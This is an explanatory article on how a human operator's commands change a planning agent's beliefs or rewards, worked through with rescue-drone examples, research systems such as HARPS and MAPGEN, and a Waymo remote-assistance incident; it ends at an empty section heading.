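# How operator commands change a planning agent's beliefs and rewards, and when they distort its objective

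## What a planning agent computes and what an operator can change

A planning agent is a computer system that chooses its actions by predicting their likely results. Search drones, driverless taxis and some insulin pumps are planning agents, and so, more loosely, is a language model that uses software tools to work through a long task. Many planning agents have a human operator who gives them commands before or during a task, such as a report of something the sensors missed or a priority. Software then has to turn each command into a change in what the agent computes with, and the same sentence can lead to quite different changes. When an operator tells a rescue drone to try the valley, she may be passing on evidence that the missing person is there, or she may mean that the valley deserves more effort than the drone was giving it. The drone could fly to the valley in either case but act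 differently after a first search there finds nothing.

### The parts of the agent

A state describes everything that matters to the task at one moment. For a search drone, it might include the drone's position, its battery charge and the missing person's location. The agent has a set of actions and a model that gives the probability of each next state after an action. Its reward function assigns a number to each outcome for how much the agent values it. Its belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states. The planner is the fixed procedure that computes a plan from all of these. "Belief" and "value" are technical terms for numbers in a computer, and using them here doesn't imply that the agent has a mind.

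The simplest standard form for such an agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It assumes that the agent always knows the present state, and that the next state depends only on the present one and the action, whatever happened earlier. Singh, Miller and Reid (2021), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, write it as a list of five items, (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′; this is the transition model. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ, usually a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. A policy names an action for every state, and the planner looks for the policy with the largest expected total

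E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ],

where E stands for the average over everything that chance may do.

A drone looking for a lost person does not know the one thing about the state that matters most. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers this case. Its mathematics comes from operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought those techniques to bear on planning in artificial intelligence. A POMDP adds two items to the five: a set Ω of possible observations, and an observation model Z(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. In place of a known state the agent carries a belief b, which gives each state s a probability b(s). After an action and an observation it computes a new belief:

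b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) × Σₛ P(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ N.

The sum applies the transition model to the old belief to predict the next state. The factor Z then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and N rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The agent's prior is its belief before a given piece of evidence arrives.

A policy in a POMDP assigns an action to each belief. If the agent has only one action left to choose, the planner picks the action a with the largest value of Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), where b(s) is the probability the agent assigns to state s and R(s, a) is the average reward of action a in that state. An operator can therefore change the choice by changing either b or R, and an observer who sees only the choice cannot tell which one she changed.

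### Planning together with a person

In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a machine can each propose, change or take over parts of the plan. Jiang and Arkin, in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the word "mixed-initiative" to 1970, when Carbonell used it to describe a teaching program that held a dialogue with students, and its first use for teams of people and robots to 1997. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. Jiang and Arkin propose a strict one, which requires each side to have the authority to seize the initiative from the other. A drone that replans whenever its operator speaks but can never overrule her does not meet this requirement, though it fits the looser definition above. Jiang and Arkin find that systems in which only the human can intervene are common in practice.

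Planning researchers at the University of Rochester took up the idea in the 1990s. *The TRAINS project*, written about four years into the work, describes the aim as a planning assistant that can hold a conversation. Each year the team built a new demonstration system around one dialogue. *TRAINS-95* (Ferguson, Allen and Miller, 1996) describes a version that more than 100 people had used. It showed a map of cities and railway lines, and a human manager had to get a set of engines to their destinations by speaking, typing or clicking. The designers deliberately weakened the route planner so that the manager had to step in. It could plan only stretches of fewer than four hops, and it picked its path at random.

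In one recorded dialogue, the program warns that bad weather at Toledo will add five hours to a route. The manager accepts the delay and moves on to the next train. He gives no reason, and the program cannot infer one. The team also informally categorized the utterances in one hour of dialogue between two people solving similar problems. Only 23% suggested courses of action, while 25% evaluated or compared options and 13% established the state of the world. One hour is a small sample, but it suggests that much of what people tell each other while planning is about the state of the world and which outcomes are better. A planning agent represents these in its beliefs and its reward function.

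NASA used mixed-initiative planning for its Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004. Each Martian day, staff on the ground built an activity plan for each rower with a system called MAPGEN (Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, *MAPGEN*). They had 19.5 hours for all of a day's ground work, and the scientists deliberately requested more observations than the rover could make. MAPGEN could produce a whole plan automatically. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* (Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues) reports that these plans fitted in nearly as many observations as possible, but operators rarely used them. An operator had to defend the plan at an approval meeting, and the automatic plans had no structure that she could easily explain. They were also often poor by standards that nobody had managed to write into the software, such as which cuts the scientists would mind least.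 Operators preferred to insert a few requests at a time while the software kept every flight rule satisfied.

### Where a command can enter

An operator's command can reach a planning agent at four places.

| Entry point | Example of a command to a search drone | Effect on planning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | "A walker saw someone in the valley this morning." | The probabilities of the states change; the rewards stay the same. |
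| Reward | "Finding people matters more than mapping the fire." | The rewards change, or the weights that balance them; the probabilities stay the same. |
| Hard limit | "Keep out of the airport's airspace." | Every plan must satisfy the condition, whatever reward that costs. |
| Action | "Turn north now." | The operator has made the choice, and the planner resumes from wherever it leads. |

Allen and Ferguson report in *Human-Machine Collaborative Planning* that a request to modify a plan almost always leaves unclear whether to change the goal or only the way of reaching it. Untrained users worked with their system to plan the evacuation of a fictitious island ahead of a hurricane. When told to send a truck to the town of Abyss instead of Bath, the system checked whether Bath was part of the plan's top-level objective. If it was, the system changed the objective and replanned. Otherwise,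 it replaced only the actions that took the truck to Bath. The two kinds of change can have very different results. "Don't send the truck to Abyss" leaves the people there to be rescued by some other means, whereas "Forget about the people at Abyss" deletes the goal of rescuing them.

A command can also be unclear about how long it applies. *Help me make a dinner!* (Behnke, Leichtmann and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a cook who asks a planning assistant for a menu without the cream sauce. She may dislike cream sauce in general or just not want it tonight, and the assistant has to store one or the other.

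Mathematically, an operator could also change the transition model or the planner itself. Designers mostly keep both fixed, and Singh and colleagues give two reasons for this. If the operator changes only the planner's inputs, the designer can treat the planner as a black box, which makes the interaction easier to build. They also believe that operators under time pressure would find it hard to edit the definitions of states and actions and would make mistakes. In their scheme, the person supplies a revised starting state and a revised objective, and the planner computes the plan. The starting state plays the role that the belief plays in a POMDP. Keeping the planner and transition model fixed also lets one run the planner with and without a command and attribute any difference between the two plans to the command.

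Singh and colleagues tested the scheme with 24 participants, who supervised simulated drones photographing vessels at sea. In each of six tasks, a participant saw a plan and then an intelligence update about something missing from the planner's model, such as fog over part of the map. The planner could not represent fog, so participants could not tell it where the fog lay. Instead, they wrote instructions in plain language, which the researchers translated by hand into linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions on a whole course of events ("always", "at some time", "until"). The planner treated these as preferences to satisfy where it could. The researchers then scored the new plans in a fuller model of the situation, giving 20 points for each goal and 10 for each preferred ordering, and deducting 1 for each action. On average, the new plans scored about 10% higher than the originals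 and about 8% lower than the best possible. Only nine of the 144 new plans failed to improve on the originals, and only one of those was worse, from a participant who had misread the update.

The fog task shows how an operator can benefit from leaving decisions to the planner. In their hand-drawn plans, many participants flew the drone around the fog, took the photograph, and then moved three cells to the next stop. Most of them had told the planner only where not to take photographs, and it found a spot for the photograph one cell from that stop.

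These results support the first reason better than the second. Operators improved plans without changing the planner's internals. The claim that editing the transition model would go wrong under pressure is reasonable, but the study didn't test it, since it set no time limit and asked no one to make such edits.

Leaving the model unchanged also has a drawback. In another task, a headwind slowed one drone, changing the effects of its actions. One participant responded by asking to switch that drone off and have the other do everything, which restricted the plan but left the model wrong. Whether an operator can report such a fact directly depends on what the designers included in the state. If the state includes wind, and the transition model specifies how wind affects flying time, the operator can report a headwind as an ordinary change of belief. If the state doesn't include wind, the operator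 has to express the information as a preference or a prohibition.

### The mission objective and the working objective

The formal definition in Singh and colleagues' paper separates two objectives. The first is what the plan has to achieve in the actual world. It corresponds to the mission objective, which is what the agent was deployed to achieve and the standard for judging its plans. The second is what the operator gives the planner in order to get a plan that achieves the first. It corresponds to the working objective, which is the reward function the planner is currently maximising, including the operator's commands.

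A command can change the objective a planner maximises even when nobody means to change the mission. Suppose a rescue service sends out a drone to find missing people, and the operator, worried about fading light, tells it to search the ridge first. The software raises the reward for searching the ridge. The planner then maximises a total in which the ridge counts extra, and it has no separate copy of the original mission to check that total against. It also has no record of the operator's reason. If a second drone takes over the ridge an hour later, the extra reward stays until somebody removes it.

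The two objectives usually differ before any command arrives. MAPGEN's automatic planner fitted in observations well but missed much of what the rover teams cared about, and Bresina and colleagues doubted that anyone could write all of it down. Ferguson and colleagues go further, arguing that the goals of a person planning with a machine change during planning and typically cannot be extracted and built into the system. If they are right, only people know part of the mission objective, and a command is one of the few ways to get some of that part into the machine.

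A change in the working objective is therefore not a fault in itself. In the drone experiment, the changes mostly improved plans by the standard that counted, but the commands did not always convey everything the participants intended. For example, in a task with a hostile vessel whose missiles could bring down a drone, the participants' hand-drawn plans scored 73.8 on average, while the plans the planner made from their instructions scored 70.7. Both beat the original plan's 65. Objective distortion, by contrast, occurs when a command leaves the agent with a plan that is worse by the mission objective, judged on the best information available. Measuring it requires comparing plans made with and without the command.

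### A rescue drone with two areas to search

A simple search problem has all these parts and can be computed by hand. A hiker is missing and is in one of two areas, A or B. The states are "hiker in A" and "hiker in B", and the hiker stays put. The drone has enough battery for one search, so its actions are "search A" and "search B". Its belief assigns a probability of 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. If it searches the area where the hiker is, it detects the hiker with probability 0.8; if it searches the other area, it finds nothing. The reward is 100 for finding the hiker and 0 otherwise. The discount factor has no effect because there is only one search.

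The average reward of searching the right area is 0.8 × 100 = 80, and that of searching the wrong one is 0. The planner weights these by the belief:

search A: 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 0 = 48

search B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 80 = 32

The drone flies to A.

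## Entering a report as a change of belief

Before the rescue drone takes off for area A, a walker phones the operator and says she saw someone in area B. The operator can enter the call as evidence, and the software weighs it against the drone's existing belief. Entering "the hiker is in B" as a fact would be unwise, because the walker may have mixed up the areas or seen somebody else.

For each state, the software needs the likelihood of the report, which is the probability that such a report would come in if that state were the true one. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each state by this likelihood and rescales the products, as a POMDP agent already does with every camera reading. The calculation treats the operator as one more sensor, with a separate observation model for the operator's reports.

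### A witness report for the drone

Suppose a walker would make this report with probability 0.6 if the hiker were in B, and with probability 0.2 if the hiker were in A. The prior is still 0.4 for B and 0.6 for A, so the products are:

B: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

A: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

Dividing each by their sum, 0.36, gives 0.67 for B and 0.33 for A. Searching B is now worth 53.3 on average and searching A 26.7, so the drone flies to B. The reward for finding the hiker is still 100.

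Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters. Likelihoods of 0.06 and 0.02 would have produced the same belief, so the operator only has to judge how many times more likely the call is if the hiker is in B than if the hiker is in A, which here is three. She doesn't need to know how often walkers phone in. The drone switches to B when the ratio exceeds 1.5, because the prior favoured A by 0.6 to 0.4.

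She may also doubt the walker. Suppose half of all such reports are worthless, arriving with probability 0.4 wherever the hiker is. The likelihood for B becomes ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.5, and the likelihood for A becomes ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.3. The probability of B then rises only to 0.20 ÷ 0.38 = 0.53. The drone still flies to B, but by a narrow margin of 42.1 to 37.9. If only 40% of the reports carry any information, the likelihood ratio drops to exactly 1.5, the breakpoint at which the two searches tie. If the witness is less reliable than that, the report still moves the belief a little, but the drone flies to A, as it would have without the call.

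### Sketches and plain-language reports

Operators don't have likelihoods ready for a phrase such as "near the pond". Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *HARPS*, built a system that produces them from a drawing. Its drone has to intercept a moving target that can drive along roads or walk across open country, while the operator watches live cameras placed around the area. The drone starts with little more than a road map, so at first it can't use "the pond" in its calculations.

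The operator first draws the pond on the map and labels it. The software simplifies the drawing; in one example it reduces 661 drawn points to an outline with 21 corners, and then to four. From those corners it computes a softmax function, which gives the probability that a person would describe a target at any given point on the map as near the pond, or as north, south, east or west of it. The probabilities change gradually across the map, so a point to the north-east counts partly as north and partly as east. When the operator states that the target is north of the pond, the function gives the likelihood of her statement for each possible target position.

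Next comes a discount for mistakes. The designers give the operator a fixed accuracy, set in advance. The software multiplies the likelihood of her actual answer by this number and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other possible answers. Burks and colleagues acknowledge that this is crude, since a person who says "east" by mistake more probably meant north-east than west. Finally, the software combines her statement with the drone's own sensor reading:

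p(s | oᵣ, oₕ) ∝ p(s) × p(oᵣ | s) × p(oₕ | s).

Here s is the state, oᵣ is the sensor reading, oₕ is the human statement, and ∝ means "equal after rescaling". Multiplying the last two factors assumes that the operator's errors are independent of the sensor's.

The drone can also ask the operator questions. Capturing the target earns a reward of 100 and each question carries a penalty of 1, so the planner asks something like "Is the target north of the farm?" only when it expects the answer to improve the search. The operator can reply yes, no or "I don't know". Some questions are about whether the target has left the road, which is part of the state, so the reply is an ordinary change of belief. But the operator can also mark a sketched area as slow or fast to cross, which changes the transition model. HARPS is an exception in this respect, because operator input usually leaves that model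 unchanged.

In simulation, over 250 trials in each condition, the drone caught the target 82% of the time with a simulated human helping and 63% of the time without. Burks and colleagues then recruited 36 people, each of whom worked with the drone in three 15-minute scenarios. The drone caught the target in 78% of runs when people could only answer its questions, 89% when they could only volunteer information and 97% when they could do both. It caught the target in 47.5% of 40 runs on its own.

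That is a large gain, and part of it must come from the cameras, which gave the participants a view the drone lacked. The study also had no condition in which people with the same cameras steered the drone directly, so it can't show whether reporting beats direct control. One hint is that participants who did badly often tried to direct the drone to particular places instead of telling it about the target. One participant knowingly entered a false report to get the drone away from a town. Several others were frustrated because the drone seemed to ignore what they told it. In some of these cases, it was responding sensibly to the report by flying to cut off an escape route.

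More reports can also make planning harder. Every labelled sketch adds new questions for the planner to consider, and the number of possible actions grows quickly. Three of the four runs with the most sketches ended without a capture, after the drone had begun repeating routes. Across all participants, though, Burks and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of sketches and success. Accuracy mattered more, since participants whose statements were more often true tended to have shorter searches.

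### Reading a suggested action as evidence

Operators often tell an agent what to do without telling it what they know. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions*, start with the example of a pilot who is flying low and knows there is another aircraft to the left. An air traffic controller recommends a left turn. The pilot wonders why that would make sense, and thinks there might be high ground ahead. The suggestion has changed the pilot's belief about the terrain, although the controller never mentioned it.

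Their method carries out the same reasoning with the agent's own policy. For each possible state, the software works out what the agent would do if it knew that state to be the true one. States in which this matches the suggested action gain probability, and the others lose it. In the simpler of two versions, the likelihood of a suggestion in state s is

τ, if the policy would choose that action in s;

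(1 − τ) ÷ (|A| − 1), if it would choose another.

|A| is the number of actions available. The number τ, greater than 0 and at most 1, is the share of the time that the designer expects the operator to suggest what the policy would choose. The resulting likelihood enters Bayes' rule like any other observation. It rests on the assumption that a suggestion depends only on the current state.

The rescue drone has two actions, searching A and searching B, and would search whichever area it knew the hiker was in. So when the operator says "search B", the likelihood is τ if the hiker is in B and 1 − τ if the hiker is in A. With τ at 0.75, the likelihood ratio is 3, the same as for the walker's report, and the probability of B rises from 0.4 to 0.67. With τ at 0.5, the suggestion has no effect on this drone. But for an agent with five actions, τ at 0.5 leaves 0.125 for each of the other four, which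 makes the ratio 4. A designer therefore can't reuse a value of τ for another agent without checking how many actions each has.

The second version makes the likelihood of a suggestion proportional to exp(λQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. An operator is then fairly likely to suggest an action almost as good as the best one, and unlikely to suggest a disastrous one. The factor λ sets how strongly the operator is assumed to favour better actions. For the drone, Q is 80 for searching the right area and 0 for the wrong one, so a λ of about 0.0137 gives the same likelihood ratio of 3 as before.

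Under this formula, an operator who changes the agent's rewards also changes how far a report moves its beliefs. Suppose someone doubles the reward for finding the hiker to 200 and leaves λ as it was. The ratio goes from 3 to 9, and the same two words from the operator now raise B to 0.86, even though nobody has learned anything new about the hiker. A designer using this formula has to rescale λ whenever the rewards change.

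Asmar and Kochenderfer tested both versions on two standard problems. In Tag, the agent chases an opponent it can see only when both are in the same cell. Each move reduces the reward by 1, and a successful tag adds 10. In RockSample, a rover must find out which rocks are worth sampling, using a sensor that works better close up. The table gives average results for Tag and for a RockSample problem with four rocks, in which each use of the sensor reduces the reward by 1. The suggestions came from a simulated adviser that knew the true state. The suggestion count includes only those that differed from the agent's own choice.

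| How the agent uses suggestions | Tag: reward | Tag: suggestions | RockSample: reward | RockSample: suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't use them | −10.7 | – | 10.1 | – |
| Obeys all of them | −1.6 | 3.7 | 16.9 | 8.4 |
| Obeys half of them | −6.8 | 15.2 | 12.7 | 7.8 |
| Changes its belief, τ = 0.99 | −1.8 | 3.1 | 16.4 | 2.8 |
| Changes its belief, τ = 0.5 | −3.6 | 3.9 | 16.3 | 3.2 |

An agent that obeys an all-knowing adviser does as well as possible, so the belief method could not earn more reward, but it needs less help. In RockSample it did almost as well with a third of the suggestions, because the agent kept what each one implied about the rocks and used it on later moves. The obedient agent carried out each order and then went back to its old belief. The belief method also held up better when the advice was poor, and still outperformed the unaided agent when more than half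 of the suggestions were random.

No people took part, however, and the simulated adviser chose its suggestions from the same policy that the agent used to interpret them. Except when the suggestions were random, the agent's model of its adviser was therefore almost correct by construction. A human operator will have habits that the policy doesn't share. The method also requires the operator and agent to have the same goal. If the operator says "search B" because the mountain rescue team can land there, the software will raise the probability that the hiker is in B without any evidence for it. Asmar and Kochenderfer describe the method as robust to poor suggestions but not to bad actors, whose suggestions would skew the belief towards the states that best explain them. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024) applies shared suggestions to planning by several agents.

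### How a belief change goes wrong

Setting a probability to 0 is dangerous because Bayes' rule multiplies the existing probability by a factor, so no later evidence can raise it above 0. Suppose the operator is so sure of the walker that she sets the probability of A to 0. Even if the drone had enough battery to search B ten times without success, its belief in B would still be exactly 1. If she had entered 0.99 for B instead, three empty searches would have lowered it to 0.44 and sent the drone to A. If the hiker can move between areas, the transition model may return some probability to A.

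In a log, this failure appears as a probability that stays at exactly 0 or 1 despite growing contrary evidence. If an observation arrives that none of the remaining states could have produced, every product is zero and the software fails when the rescaling step divides by zero. Asmar and Kochenderfer's first formula allows this if a designer sets τ to 1; the highest value in their reported experiments was 0.99. Particle filters, which HARPS uses, can rule out states by accident. They represent a belief by a finite sample of possible states, and a confident report may leave part of the map with no samples. Keeping every likelihood slightly above zero prevents the problem in the formula, and adding a few random samples after each update reduces it in particle filters.

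Double counting is harder to notice. The walker might also call the police, who pass the sighting on to the operator, and she enters it again. The software multiplies by 3 a second time and B goes to 0.86. The drone flies to B, as it would have done anyway, so the first flight doesn't reveal the error. The error matters if the drone finds nothing there and has battery for another search. If the report was entered once, the empty search cuts B from 0.67 to 0.29 and the drone moves on to A, but if it was entered twice, B falls only to 0.55 and the drone searches the same ground again. To catch this, the software has to store where each report came from, because the belief doesn't include that information.

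An operator can also cause double counting without repeating anyone. In Burks and colleagues' formal statement of the HARPS problem, she sees the drone's current belief on the map. If she relies on the map to report that the target is probably north of the farm, the drone counts its own evidence twice. Asmar and Kochenderfer's implementation partly guards against double counting by skipping the update when a suggestion matches what the agent was already going to do. Once "search B" has turned the drone towards B, repeating the suggestion has no effect. They adopted this rule to save computing time, and in their simulations it made a negligible difference to the results.

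A stale report is a true statement about an earlier state. If the hiker stays put, a sighting from this morning is as good as one from a minute ago. But suppose a hiker in B moves to A with probability 0.2 each hour and never returns, and the walker's call reaches the operator two hours late. The software should apply the report to the belief that held at the time of the sighting, which gives 0.67 for B, and then run the transition model forward two hours. This gives 0.67 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.43 for B, so the drone should search A. If the software treats the sighting as fresh, it applies the full ratio of 3 to the current, lower prior of 0.26 and gets 0.51, which sends the drone to B. Reports therefore need both the time of observation and the time of entry, and a gap between them is a sign that the report may be stale.

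The last failure is to trust an operator too much. If only 30% of the walker's reports carry information, the correct belief in B is 0.47 and the best plan is to search A, for an average reward of 42.1. Software that treats her as fully reliable sends the drone to B, where the true average is 37.9. This distorts the objective even though the reward function hasn't changed. Detecting the error takes a record of past reports, because even a good witness is sometimes wrong in a single search. If the hiker turns up in the favoured area in only half of the cases where the software gave that area a probability of 0.67, the assumed reliability is too high.

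How much this matters depends on what the agent can find out afterwards. Burks and colleagues varied a simulated operator's true accuracy and the accuracy that the drone assumed, with 50 trials for each combination. True accuracy clearly affected the number of captures, but assumed accuracy had no clear effect on average, although underestimating the operator seemed slightly safer than overestimating her. An operator who was right only 30% of the time was still useful if the drone assumed 30% accuracy, because it could treat her answers as evidence for the opposite. But this drone could recover from a wrong answer because it had ten minutes, its own camera and the chance to ask again, while other agents have to act on a single answer.

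### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, employs people who answer questions from its cars. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an unusual pattern of cones, where the car's software prompts a remote worker to say which lane the cones are meant to close. The worker can watch the car's exterior cameras live, rewind the video and view a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. She can also mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex situations, propose a path.

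An answer about the cones changes the software's beliefs, while a proposed path suggests an action. By Waymo's account, the software treats neither as binding. It evaluates the input, stays in control of the vehicle and keeps using new information while it waits and after the reply, because the scene may change. This is the right design against stale reports. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo added that the workers respond to requests from the car and don't monitor cars continuously. About 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The median one-way connection delay was about 150 milliseconds from centres in the United States and 250 from those abroad, not including the time a person needs to look and decide.

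Some critics think this understates the workers' role. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the company has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", even if they don't operate the cars fully by remote control. The disagreement depends partly on how strongly a worker's answer affects what the software does. If a "no" from the worker nearly always determines what the car does next, she has in effect made the driving decision, even if the software could have done something else.

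*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report published in March by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happened in Austin, Texas, after a remote worker gave a Waymo car a wrong answer. On the morning of January 12, 2026, the empty car was driving along East Oltorf Street when it came to a school bus picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and Texas law required traffic to stop. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

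Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles, presumably driven by people, passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause, so its account gives the order of events but not how much the answer contributed. Still, the answer was false, and the car had remained stopped until it received the answer.

Suppose, for illustration, that the software had put the probability of active signals at 0.9 before asking, and assumed that workers are right 95% of the time. A "no" would then have lowered the probability to 0.32. A one-in-three chance of children crossing the road is still good reason to stay stopped. If the answer did set the car moving, the software must have started from a much lower probability, treated the answer as close to certain, or put too small a penalty on passing a loading bus. The car's cameras also had the bus in view after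 the reply, but this further evidence didn't stop the car. We would expect that if the software gave the report too much weight, though a failure to recognise the signals would look the same from outside.

Most of what is publicly known about Waymo and school buses concerns a different fault. In December 2025 the company recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, traces the problem to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then conclude that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to this behaviour, all from September 25 to November 14, 2025. The filing places the error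 in the car's own calculation and does not mention a remote worker's answer. The repair gave staying stopped for the bus priority over getting out of its way.

The January incident happened after Waymo finished installing that repair on November 17. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, as The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Most of the violations under review took place after Waymo said it had updated the whole fleet, and the agency has not yet determined their causes. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The official record confirms one violation that directly followed a worker's false answer, but it doesn't yet show whether there were others, or how often a worker's answer prevented one.

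### Planners who adjust demand forecasts

In stock control, a company can check human reports against results, because it can eventually compare every forecast with actual sales. In many companies, software forecasts the demand for each product, and a planner then adjusts the forecast for something the software doesn't account for, such as a promotion or the loss of a large customer. These companies base orders and production on the adjusted forecast. The adjustment changes the system's prediction but not its ordering rule.

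Large adjustments are likely to help more often than small ones, because a planner who makes a large change probably has specific news, while a small change may be little more than tinkering. A planner who hopes for good sales may also adjust upwards too readily. A company can test both expectations on its own products by sorting past adjustments by size and direction, then comparing the error of each adjusted forecast with that of the original.

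The usual procedure does not correct for this because it takes the adjusted number as final. Bayes' rule would instead weight the planner's information and the original forecast by how reliable each had been, which a company can estimate from its records if it keeps the original forecasts alongside the adjusted ones. The software would then apply only part of an upward adjustment from a planner who habitually overestimates, but might apply almost all of a downward one. A single accuracy figure for each operator, of the kind HARPS assumes, would not capture that difference.

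If a planner reports only a final number, the software can't separate the news in it from the planner's misreading of data the software already had. If the planner instead reports the news itself, for instance that a competitor has closed a shop, the software determines how much weight to give it.

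## Entering a priority as a change of reward

An operator may want a different plan without having new information about where the hiker is. For instance, she may want the drone to favour area B because the mountain rescue team can land a helicopter there but not in area A. Her command should then change the reward function, while the belief stays at 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

Kelley and Ouimet designed an interface for the US Navy that lets an operator enter a priority by clicking on a heat map, which uses colour to represent numbers. Each click raises or lowers the reward at that place, and the planner then makes a new plan by the same procedure as before. Their paper reports no trial results, so it doesn't show whether operators click in useful places or whether the new plans are better.

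Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems*, describe a touchscreen on which the operator of a robot swarm can enter priorities by shading areas for the robots to explore or avoid. They tested the system in a simulator with up to 50 robots, and in the field with a smaller team under OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. A command stays in force until the operator enters another, so she can do other work in the meantime.

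The shading stands for an area's "relative importance", which the operator may judge for different reasons. She may shade one area as important because she expects a valuable target there. She may mark another as unimportant because she expects to find nothing, or because something in it could disable the robots. The software receives a single number in each case. If a robot later crosses the second area safely, the software can't tell from the number whether the crossing has removed the operator's reason for marking the area unimportant.

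### From a rescuer's priorities to a reward map

Clicking on every part of a large search area would take too long. *Human-Centered Autonomy for UAS Target Search* (Ray, Laouar and colleagues, 2023) uses software to work out the map from a few hints. A UAS, or uncrewed aerial system, is a drone and its equipment. In the paper's scenario, a fly-fisherman has failed to return from a day trip near Boulder, Colorado. The operator can name priorities such as trails, sketch an area and attach a phrase to it such as "north of the bridge", and mark waypoints for the drone to visit or avoid.

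The software divides the map into cells 100 metres across and describes each cell by its features. One feature is closeness to a trail, computed as exp(−d ÷ 100) for a distance of d metres, which gives 1 on the trail and 0.37 at 100 metres. Others measure closeness to roads, buildings, streams, water bodies and trees. Each labelled sketch adds a further feature, computed with the kind of softmax function that HARPS uses. The operator's reward for a cell g is a weighted sum,

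r(g) = θ₁ φ₁(g) + θ₂ φ₂(g) + …,

where each φ is a feature and each θ is its weight.

A priority raises the software's starting estimate of the weight for that feature, and the software then uses the waypoints to adjust all the weights. It assumes that an operator marks a cell as one to visit, rather than one to avoid, with probability exp(r) ÷ (1 + exp(r)), where r is the cell's reward. This probability is 0.5 for a reward of 0 and 0.88 for a reward of 2. The software looks for weights that make the operator's marks likely while staying close to the starting estimates. This applies Bayes' rule to what the operator wants and leaves the drone's belief about the fisherman unchanged.

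The planner adds this map to two other rewards, a penalty of 1 for every step and a reward of 1,000 for finding the fisherman. The drone collects the operator's reward for a cell only on its first visit, so the state must include which cells it has already entered.

Five members of a volunteer rescue team marked up paper maps, and the researchers later entered the marks and ran 400 simulated searches for each rescuer, 100 from each of four starting points. The drone found the fisherman before its battery ran low in 57.6% of runs on average, compared with 39.1% for a baseline that flew through the waypoints and then swept the sketched areas in parallel lines. The advantage ranged from about 5 percentage points with one rescuer's input to 31 with another's.

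It is hard to say how much of this gain came from the reward map. The baseline received the sketches, the waypoints to visit and the "inside" and "near" phrases, but not the priorities, the compass directions or the places to avoid. It also followed fixed patterns, while the new system planned with a belief about the fisherman. Separating the effect of the map from that of the planner would require testing the same planner without the operator's map, which Ray and colleagues did not do.

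They also report that their system collected about 15 times as much reward per step as the baseline (3.58 against 0.232). The share of fishermen found is a better measure for comparing the two, because the reward includes the operator's map, which their planner was maximising and the baseline was not given.

Some of the rescuers' priorities may have reflected beliefs about where the missing person was. A rescuer looking for a missing fly-fisherman might mark the streams because she expects him to be near one. Ray and colleagues considered using the operator's map as an estimate of the fisherman's location, but decided against it so that his location would remain uncertain. However, the simulated locations came from a model that the chief of the same rescue team had helped build. If he and the rescuers had similar ideas about where fishermen get lost, the reward map contained evidence about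 location, and the drone benefited from that evidence without adding it to its belief.

A follow-up, *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026), replaced the paper maps with a working interface called RINAO. Ten public-safety experts used it to prepare a search for an overdue backpacker. They also drew flight paths, and inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method, inferred another set of weights from these paths for comparison.

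RINAO's map came closer than the comparison method's to the experts' ratings of 21 places, with an average error of 0.025 against 0.062. However, the error measure divides by each method's stated uncertainty, so a method with higher stated uncertainty gets a lower error for the same mistake. When the experts chose between pairs of flight paths, RINAO's reward map matched their choices 57% of the time and the comparison method 49%, a difference that could easily be chance with ten people. This weaker result matters more for planning, because a planner has to choose paths. The researchers had not yet tried the interface with a search planner or an aircraft.

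The experts also gave the same instruction in different ways. To send the drone to the southern valley, some asked it to enter that valley, one told it not to enter the northern valley, and one drew the northern valley as a no-fly area. RINAO treats even a no-fly area as a strongly weighted preference for staying outside, so a large enough reward inside could outweigh it.

### Rewards along a partner's route

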